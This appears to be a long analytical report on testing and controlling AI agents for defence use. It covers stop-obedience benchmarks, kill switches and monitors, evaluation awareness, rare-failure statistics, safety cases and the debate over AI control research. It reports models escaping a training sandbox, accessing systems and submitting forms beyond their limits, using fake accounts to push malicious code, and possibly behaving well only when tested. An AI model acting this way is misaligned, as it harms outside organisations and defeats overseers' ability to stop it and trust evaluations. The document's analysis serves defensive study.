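ControlBench does show that written restrictions and add-ons of this kind are poor protection in difficult cases. Li and colleagues observed agents treating a restriction as a preference expressed in conversation rather than as a binding command. They conclude that separate software should check actions and be able to block them. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not test it. The SafeSkills and AutoSkills results provide little evidence about a server that refuses the request outright.

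*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a better design for testing obedience. An agent checks the health of a server, a harmless job with several steps. After its first or second command, it receives an order to halt at the operator's request. To pass, it must issue no further commands and report why it stopped. A comparison condition without the order shows whether the agent would otherwise have finished the job. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are much older than today's leading models, but another team could repeat it on any agent.

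Nobody appears to have published ControlBench results for newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), which tests whether agents stop when an earlier stage of an analysis has failed. It therefore measures self-restraint, a form of the model's own deferral, rather than obedience to a command. With ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra stopped in 23% of the cases where it should have and continued in 82% of the others. When the researchers told the agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, Astra's correct stops rose to 79%, but its correct continuations fell to 67%.

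The new instruction's value depends on how often stopping is right. With it, Astra gained 56 points where it should stop and lost 15 where it should continue. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only when more than about 21% of decisions call for a stop. If continuing wrongly is much worse than stopping wrongly, as with a satellite request that reveals a secret, the instruction is worth adding even when fewer decisions call for a stop.

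Other agents responded less to the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro still stopped correctly in only 23% of cases, and 12 of the 13 agents remained below 50%. Astra's improvement held up in a repeat experiment with 16 pairs of tasks, where it handled an average of 10 pairs correctly, up from 2.3. So a newer model can be much better at stopping than its first results suggest, but an office cannot assume the same sentence will work on the next model it buys.

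### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

A system that stops a model from outside does not depend on the model's agreement, but it can still fail. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

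OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved this work to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

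OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company now uses to track every research job that runs a model and to halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the steps. A monitor examines a model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or suspends the job. To suspend a job, the monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if not. The delay arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can take up to 35 seconds to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

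At 10,000 actions an hour, a fleet of agents would take about 28,000 actions in the 168 minutes that the September run could have lasted after going wrong. If the agents had halted within 35 seconds of the person acknowledging the alert, the total would have been about 3,100. Only about 97 of those would have come during the 35 seconds, and the rest while the monitor was detecting the problem and the person was responding. After fixing the shutdown, OpenAI therefore has more to gain from faster detection than from cutting the last 35 seconds.

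Control Room stops the model's output, but a program that an agent has already started on another machine could presumably keep running until someone stopped it too. The system covers research rather than the models that customers use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI handles those through a more centralised service that can already withdraw a model.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job that depends on it stops. That is sensible for research, where a false stop mainly wastes time and money. But a military unit might lose all its agents at once in the middle of an operation, which is close to what worried the appeals court in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It would need separate stop systems for separate groups of agents, or a reduced mode in which the agents could finish essential work with fewer permissions.

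OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the halt as part of a wider plan. The company relies on sandboxes during research, close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It also says a training job now stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This kind of step failed in September, so regular drills would be better evidence that the stop works than its design.

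Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, or exceeded the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

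Agents routinely submit forms, so cases like these are hard for a ranking system. The monitor has to identify this form as sensitive and the website as real rather than part of a test. Anthropic has separately built a classifier for more obvious trouble, such as an aggressive attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay of a halt, but only for the kinds of action the classifier detects.

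*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Both companies therefore ended up using the bluntest form of least privilege, disconnecting the model from the internet. They could do this because an evaluation or a training run can use an imitation of the outside world. The analyst's agent needs current reports, real databases and a real satellite, so her office can remove some of its connections but not all. The office can still rehearse a stop on the working system during a quiet hour, time each step from the first alert to the last action, and check what the agent left half finished.

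## Can tests predict how an agent will behave on a mission?

The official who approves the office's agent for a mission needs to know what it will do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, but a rehearsal in a quiet hour shows only how it behaves under those conditions. For its fifth control challenge, DARPA wants tests that "credibly predict" an agent's performance. It doubts that today's benchmarks can do this, because they are fixed sets of tasks that leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and because a capable agent may learn to recognise them.

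### Why a good score may not carry over

Suppose the office tests the agent on 1,000 old reports that analysts have already ranked, and the agent agrees with them on 95%. The old reports are all in English and about a land border, and the agent received them one at a time with every database working. On the mission it will get reports in three languages about a port, hundreds at once, while one database is down. The office can trust the 95% for work like the test, but it hasn't measured how often the agent would agree with analysts under the mission's conditions.

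Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet.

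Test questions can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. If an agent has seen 30% of the questions and gets all of those right, but would get only 80% of new ones right, it scores 86% (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80) instead of 80%. Testers can prevent this by keeping their questions private. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Questions stay private only if the model runs on the tester's own machines, because a developer that hosts the model can see whatever the tester sends it.

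Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests can't measure how much better the next model is. DARPA wants "dynamic" benchmarks that testers keep renewing, which would help with both contamination and saturation.

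### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because new test questions don't remove it. A model may recognise a test from unusually tidy files, an invented company name or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. If it behaves well only when it notices such signs, it will pass the test and behave differently on a real mission.

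In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have become far more capable since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, lists as a limitation that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

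A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether recognising the test changed its behaviour. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An agency choosing a model needs to know which explanation is right, because an improvement that depends on recognising tests would disappear on a mission.

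The researcher Ajeya Cotra has a similar worry about published alignment scores. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

The error can also go the other way, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation, so the incidents don't show whether it would have acted the same way if it had known the systems belonged to real organisations.

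### How an average hides inconsistency

Even if a model treats tests like any other work, its average score can make it look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four: an original and three variants that change a name, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

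The Google researchers compared the usual score, the share of single attempts that were right, with a much stricter one. A model attempts each of the four questions in a family four times, and the strict score is the chance that it gets all 16 attempts right.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
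| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on single attempts and by 29 points on the strict score. Refusals explain some of that difference. Opus refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. An office would count a refusal to do harmless work as a failure too.

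If Astra's mistakes fell at random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70%. The real figure is higher because its mistakes cluster on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. The office can find consistent failures by trying many different tasks once each, but it has to repeat tasks to find the intermittent ones.

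A model's success on one task was weak evidence that it would succeed on a very similar one. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family of four similar questions, the mistakes were in most cases confined to one question. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. This is a problem for an office that plans to have one company's model check another's, because both may make the same mistake.

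People are also poor judges of which tasks a model will do well. Models tended to fail on the kinds of question that people got right most often. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that counts ships in satellite images needs more testing than an analyst would think necessary.

Test results also depend on the agent's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on the strict measure when it reasoned at length and 35% at its low setting. An office that tests its agent at the high setting and then uses the low one to save money can't rely on those results to predict how the agent will behave.

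These figures overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Even people answered only about 91% of the original questions correctly. The test also consists of single questions answered without tools. An agent that works through 50 steps has more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to notice and correct one.

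### How many trials would show that a failure is rare?

Some failures are so serious that even one in 100,000 tasks is too many. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

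**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the office therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 470,000 trials in all.

At two minutes a trial, 100 copies of the agent could finish that many trials in just over four days. People would take much longer to check the results. At five minutes each, they would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's working time.

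An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent must fail only about once in 1.3 million trials.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a busy office. If its agents take 10,000 actions an hour, they will fail about once every ten hours. To show that they would fail no more than once a year, the office would need about 263 million trials without a failure.

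The 3/n rule also assumes that the test resembles the mission, that the trials are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test. The table shows the highest failure rate still possible after 300,000 clean trials if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Problem | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
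| Graders notice only half of the failures | 1 in 50,000 |
| The agent recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in them | 1 in 10,000 |
| The trials repeat the same 1,000 tasks 300 times each | About 1 in 330 |
| 5% of the mission's work is of a kind that nobody tested | About 1 in 20 |
| The agent recognises every test | No limit |

In the third row, only 30,000 of the trials are informative. If a is the share of tests that the agent recognises, the limit becomes 3/(n × (1 − a)), but the office doesn't know a. In the row on untested work, the agent might fail every time a report concerns a port, and extra trials on border reports would not reveal it, however many the office ran.

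Searches for failures can also miss them in practice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases like its four incidents, but missed a set of records containing one of them. It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring to the extent that the second search could recognise such cases.

### Disturbing the environment on purpose

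DARPA wants testers to intervene in the agent's environment instead of only watching the agent at work. Suppose that, in the office's records, the agent misranks 2% of reports on quiet days and 6% on busy ones. The volume of reports might be the cause, or busy days might bring harder reports. To find out, testers can send a quiet day's reports at the speed of a busy day. If the error rate stays at 2%, volume alone isn't the cause of the extra errors.

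For the analyst's agent, testers might:

- cut off a database halfway through a task
- make two trusted sources contradict each other
- move the priority from the border to the port after the agent has started
- delay the analyst's answer by an hour.

Testers would run each task with and without a disturbance and compare the results. They would compare two versions of an agent the same way, but change the agent instead of its surroundings. An interventional version of ControlBench could impose its restrictions midway through a task.

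DARPA also wants these tests to run in a closed loop, where the environment responds to what the agent does. If the agent cancels a satellite pass, the image doesn't arrive, and the agent has to cope without it. A fixed set of questions can't test this, because the questions don't change with the agent's earlier actions.

The same method can measure the effect of evaluation awareness. Testers change only the signs that the task is a test, for example by replacing an invented company name with a realistic one. If the agent takes no harmful actions in 1,000 runs with the signs and 12 in 1,000 without them, its good record depended on recognising the test. If it takes none in either set, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have recognised both versions as tests.

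Testers can't try every combination of disturbances. With 20 kinds of disturbance, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every pair would take 570,000 trials without a failure. A clumsy disturbance may also make the test easier for the agent to recognise, and testers can't include disturbances that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

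Engineers in other fields can estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur by chance. One method is importance sampling, in which they test mainly dangerous situations and then correct for how often those situations occur. Suppose reports with confusingly similar harbour names make up 1 in 1,000 of the agent's tasks, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. Such mistakes then occur in an average of 1 in 100,000 tasks. In 10,000 trials using only confusing names, testers would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. They would learn nothing about serious mistakes in the other 999 in every 1,000 tasks.

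Another method, called splitting, divides a failure into stages. A leak might require the agent to open the wrong file (1 time in 50), copy a detail from it (1 in 40), and miss the problem when it checks its draft (1 in 50). All three would happen in about 1 task in 100,000 (50 × 40 × 50). Testers save the agent's state each time it reaches a stage and start many new runs from there. With 5,000 runs at each stage, they could estimate the overall rate from 15,000 runs. This works only if they can restart the agent from a saved state and the failure follows the path they expect.

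Testers can also extrapolate from near misses, as engineers use a few decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. They might record how close each of the agent's drafts came to revealing a secret and fit a curve to the worst ones. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the data, and an agent that waits for a particular opportunity may produce no near misses.

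### An assurance case for the analyst's agent

DARPA wants test results to support an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. People in many industries call this a safety case. The case would also draw on interpretability, monitoring and containment.

Suppose the office expects the agent to draft 2,500 satellite requests during a six-month watch on the port, and the head of the unit will accept at most a 5% chance that any of them reveals a secret interest. The main claim of the case is that the risk stays within this limit, which allows one leak in 50,000 requests. Proving this by testing the agent alone would take 150,000 clean trials.

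The office can argue instead that a leak requires two failures, because the agent has to draft a revealing request and the analyst has to sign it. If at most one in 2,000 drafts is revealing, and the analyst misses at most 4% of those, the leak rate is at most 0.05% × 4%, or 1 in 50,000 drafts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a revealing request at most once in 2,000 times | 6,000 realistic trials without one | The agent recognised the trials, or the port work differs from them |
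| The analyst misses at most 4% of revealing requests | She caught all 75 that testers planted | Real ones are harder to spot, or she checks less carefully in a crisis |
| No request leaves without her signature | The server refused every unsigned request in a test | Somebody changes the settings later |
| The office is running the agent it tested | Matching hashes for the model and its instructions | A supplier changes an outside tool |

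This evidence is much easier to collect than 150,000 trials. Each of the first two limits holds with 95% confidence, so the office can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The multiplication is the weakest part of the argument, because the drafts that the agent gets wrong may also be the ones that the analyst finds hardest to judge. If she missed 41% of them, as students in the flight simulation did when their computer aid failed to flag an event, the chance of at least one leak in six months would rise from 5% to about 40%. The office should therefore spend its next week of testing on more realistic planted requests rather than on another 6,000 trials of the agent.

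A case also has to state when it expires. This one should expire if the office installs a new model, moves the watch to another region or replaces the analyst. Somebody also has to keep checking the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

### How aviation and nuclear safety compare

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion for each hour of flight. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly without stopping for more than 340 years to demonstrate this. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and duplicate the important ones. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about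 once in ten billion hours. Regulators generally don't accept a failure probability for software. They require developers to trace every requirement through the code to a test.

An AI developer can't easily copy either method. Duplication helps much less when models from different companies make the same mistakes, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. Nobody can trace requirements through a model's billions of numbers. An airliner's design also stays much the same for years, so its operators learn from millions of flights, whereas an office may replace its agent after a few months.

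Britain's nuclear regulator is reluctant to believe that any single computer system will fail less than about once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. A plant operator that needs a lower failure rate has to add a second system of a different kind, often a much simpler one. Defence agencies could adopt the same rule. They would cap how reliable they assume an agent to be, however well it tests, and for anything beyond that rely on a simple safeguard, such as a server that refuses unsigned requests.

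A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An office that has used an agent for months without an incident could easily make the same mistake.

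### What METR found in Anthropic's case

AI companies have only recently begun to write documents like these. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By its August 2026 report, the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

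Anthropic bases the misalignment part of the August report on eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of this were wrong. It supports the claim about hidden misalignment with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Some of this evidence supports only the conclusion that misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the company needs to combine it.

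Combining methods helps less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and each of three methods misses the problem half the time but never raises a false alarm. If the methods fail independently and all three find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.4%. If they always fail together because of a shared cause, such as evaluation awareness, it falls only to about 5%.

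METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

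The criticism matters even though METR agreed with the conclusion. If Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" whether or not the risk had risen, the next "low" rating will be very weak evidence that the risk is low. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable, and their safeguards may not improve at the same time.

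Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A critical review is fairly credible when the company could have blocked it, but outsiders might not learn of a review that the company did block.

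METR had more access when it examined another part of the same report, on AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the corresponding section of the February report, had found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

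### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of its safeguards, the company says it requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because the dangers change. A safety case for research can depend mainly on the sandbox, while one for public release has to cover millions of users whom the company doesn't supervise.

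Someone reviewing a case for the training run that reached the internet in September could have listed "the automatic stop may not work" as a doubt and withheld approval until the company tested it.

Outsiders can check a safety case only if its claims are specific. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is ahead of the science, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could verify or falsify. A claim that "the risk is low" is hard to disprove, but a claimed rate of 1 in 2,000 would be in serious doubt if a revealing draft appeared in the first hundred. An agency can ask a developer for specific claims like this when it buys an agent, but it will have to test some of them itself, because the developer doesn't know how many reports arrive in a crisis or how carefully the analyst reads them at three in the morning.

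## What would count as a breakthrough?

DARPA's target for AI Forge is "strong, verifiable evidence of bounded, auditable, and reliable model behavior", but its guide gives no failure rate, speed or level of confidence that would count as success. It would therefore be much harder to show that AI Forge had missed its target than to show that a developer's claim of one failure in 2,000 drafts was wrong.

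Suppose two teams build sandboxes for the analyst's agent. One reports that no agent got out in 1,000 trials, which is still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. The other proves that a database server can never accept a request outside its approved list, but examines nothing else. Both teams could fairly claim strong, verifiable evidence, and an official would have no agreed way to choose between them.

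DARPA has a good reason not to set one number for every team, since filing reports and directing missiles call for very different standards. It could still require each team to set its own number before starting work. DARPA also counts shared tools, common standards and a lasting partnership between government, universities and companies as part of AI Forge's success, but the programme could achieve all three without solving any of the five control challenges.

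### Does control need a breakthrough at all?

Early advocates of control in the narrow sense, at Redwood Research, thought companies could manage without a breakthrough. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, quotes their claim that "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required" to meet their standard for the first AI systems useful enough to transform research or the economy.

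DARPA has different systems, threats and guarantees in mind:

| | AI Forge | Early advocates of narrow control |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Today's agents, with groundwork for more capable ones | The first transformative AI systems, but not much stronger ones |
| Threats | Badly specified goals, unfamiliar situations and unexpected behaviour, as well as untrustworthy agents | Systems that deliberately work against their safeguards |
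| Guarantee | Evidence that a system reliably does what people intend | No unacceptable outcome, even if the system is misaligned |

The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem. The office doesn't need new science to stop the agent from sending a satellite request alone, because engineers already know how to build a server that refuses any request without the analyst's signature. But nobody knows how to show in advance that the agent will rank reports about the port correctly in a crisis. Narrow control deals with the first problem, while DARPA wants solutions to both.

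Redwood's claim is also compatible with many failures. OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work in September, but fixing it did not require solving a scientific problem, because the company already knew how to stop a program.

METR's reviewers attribute the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited capabilities. If they are right, the safeguards have not yet had to provide the protection that Redwood expects of them.

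### Is control research aimed at the wrong risk?

Wentworth accepts that control might work as its advocates describe but doubts that it matters much. He thinks most of the danger of human extinction, or of people permanently losing power, comes from superintelligence rather than from the weaker systems that precede it.

Companies hope to use those weaker systems to work out how to align stronger ones. Wentworth argues that this plan can fail without any AI system deceiving anyone. Suppose a company asks its best model how to align a superintelligence, and the model produces a plausible solution with a subtle mistake. The researchers cannot safely build a superintelligence to test the solution, so they miss the mistake and the company goes ahead. Wentworth calls such plausible but bad work "slop". Safeguards against sabotage would not have helped, because the mistake was not deliberate.

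He describes several variants. The model may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite idea. The company's leaders may only want to look responsible, or a large organisation may implement a simplified version of a good solution. In each case, researchers could correctly conclude that the model was not scheming and still get a disastrous answer from it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not persuaded that control should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was valuable under a wide range of assumptions. He thought control also included getting useful research out of systems that would rather sabotage it, and he expected some control methods to reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent systems.

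Wentworth replied eight months later that Shlegeris had not argued against the core of his criticism, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central point. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite, and neither had fully argued for his view.

Other readers raised further points:

- Companies could use controlled AI systems to build superintelligence faster, so safety research might never catch up. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage, though he did not say it was wrong.
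- People may not need to align a superintelligence themselves. They could aim for successors that are at least as trustworthy as humans, which is easier, and let those systems continue the work.
- Controlled systems could help to produce convincing evidence of danger, which might persuade companies to slow down.

One commenter illustrated the disagreement with invented numbers. In this example, early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and later ones a 99% risk. Spending an extra billion dollars on control halves the risk from early systems, while spending the same amount on alignment cuts the risk from later systems by one percentage point.

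| Where the extra billion goes | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth the money. But alignment adds 18 times as much as control in this example, which supports Wentworth's priorities. The comparison depends heavily on the later risk. If that were also 10%, and a billion dollars could halve either risk, either kind of spending would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 81% to 85.5%.

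The model also treats the two risks as separate. If an early system sabotaged the research meant to align later ones, controlling that early system would reduce the later risk too. This is the best argument for Shlegeris's side, but it depends on early systems being inclined to sabotage, and the two men did not resolve whether they would be.

Wentworth's distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check has held up well so far. The AI agents that beat experienced alignment researchers were working on faults that a benchmark could measure. Simple checks may not be enough for work that is hard to check. One commenter suggested asking a model the same question in two wordings and comparing the answers. But another pointed out that if human experts share a mistaken belief, and the model learned from their ratings, the answers may agree and still be wrong.

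An intelligence office could face the same problem long before superintelligence. Suppose its AI agent writes a fluent but false assessment that a shipment has left port. The agent stays in its sandbox, the log shows no violations, and the analyst signs the report. The office has met the narrow standard of control but has misinformed its government. A breakthrough in containment would therefore leave a large part of the problem unsolved for defence use.

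### Could control theory supply the guarantees?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants AI researchers to make more use of the mathematics that engineers use to control aircraft and power systems. He argues that most work on alignment consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to generalise results or compare methods. Control theorists instead start from equations for how a system changes and prove what a controller can achieve.

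Suppose the office tracks how far the share of reports that the agent marks as urgent has drifted from its target. Let w be today's drift, u the correction that staff apply, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) a random disturbance. Tomorrow's drift is

**w − u + ξ**

If each day's cost is w² + u², large drifts and large corrections are both expensive. The best rule balances the two. The total future cost caused by a drift of w is P × w², where P satisfies

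**P² = P + 1**

so P is about 1.618. The staff should correct a share P/(1 + P) of the drift each day, or about 62%. If the disturbances average zero and are independent from day to day, no other rule has a lower average cost in the long run.

Perrier gives a similar but larger example. One controller adjusts the numbers inside a model during training, and another estimates them from a noisy measurement of the model's output and makes small corrections. Under the example's assumptions, he can derive the best combination of the two. He also proposes a ten-layer scheme, from computer hardware to laws and institutions, so that researchers can specify where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. For instance, a badly designed supply of training data could undermine a good filter on the model's outputs.

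Critics object that frontier models are too complicated for this approach because they have billions of parameters, respond irregularly to changes and develop behaviour that nobody designed. Even if someone wrote down the right equations, a computer might take too long to solve them.

Perrier replies that control theorists have methods for systems they understand only partly. Under the office's rule, for example, if a correction has twice the expected effect, the staff overshoot the target, but the drift still shrinks. The rule fails only when the effect is more than about 3.2 times what they expected, because each correction then leaves a larger drift than the one it was meant to fix. Engineers can therefore prove that a controller is safe for a range of possible systems. He adds that many practical controllers use approximate solutions and look only a short way ahead.

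That answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to know the range. An aircraft designer can measure how a wing responds to gusts and estimate the worst gust it will meet. But the analyst's agent will read reports that nobody has written yet, use tools that suppliers may change, and receive instructions that can completely change its task. Nobody can list everything that might disturb it or estimate how strong each disturbance would be.

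The proof also covers only the quantity in the equation, not whether the agent marks the right reports as urgent. Perrier rightly answers that anyone who optimises a measure faces this difficulty, but a proof does not remove it.

His proposal is most promising for narrow, measurable quantities, such as the length of a queue or the distance between two aircraft. A breakthrough would require a model of an agent simple enough to support a proof and accurate enough for the proof to apply to a frontier system. Perrier lists developing such models as future research. The scientists and officials who met in Singapore also concluded that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind about how frontier systems behave.

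### How HACMS turned proofs into assurance

DARPA has already helped to turn formal proofs from laboratory work into something a military pilot could rely on. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used them to protect vehicles from attackers who tried to take control over a network. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it worked.

The programme began with several vehicles, including a small commercial quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter called the Unmanned Little Bird. A team of professional testers had six weeks and full access to the designs and code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle.

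Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any command without valid credentials and that any valid command it received would eventually reach the motors. After 16 months they returned it to the testers, who failed to break into it in another six weeks.

The second phase had a harder test and is the most relevant to AI agents. The researchers divided the computer that handled each vehicle's mission into two compartments, separated by the seL4 kernel. One held the proven software, and the other held ordinary, unproven software, including a camera program. The testers received full control of the second compartment. They could destroy the camera program, but they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

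The testers later repeated the attempt while the helicopter was in the air with two pilots on board, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a later test on a light ground vehicle.

The HACMS results were convincing for three reasons. The testers attacked the vehicles before and after the changes, so DARPA could see the improvement. They knew everything about the design, so the vehicles' security did not depend on secrecy. And because the researchers had proved that the compartments were separate, the result did not depend only on those testers' skill.

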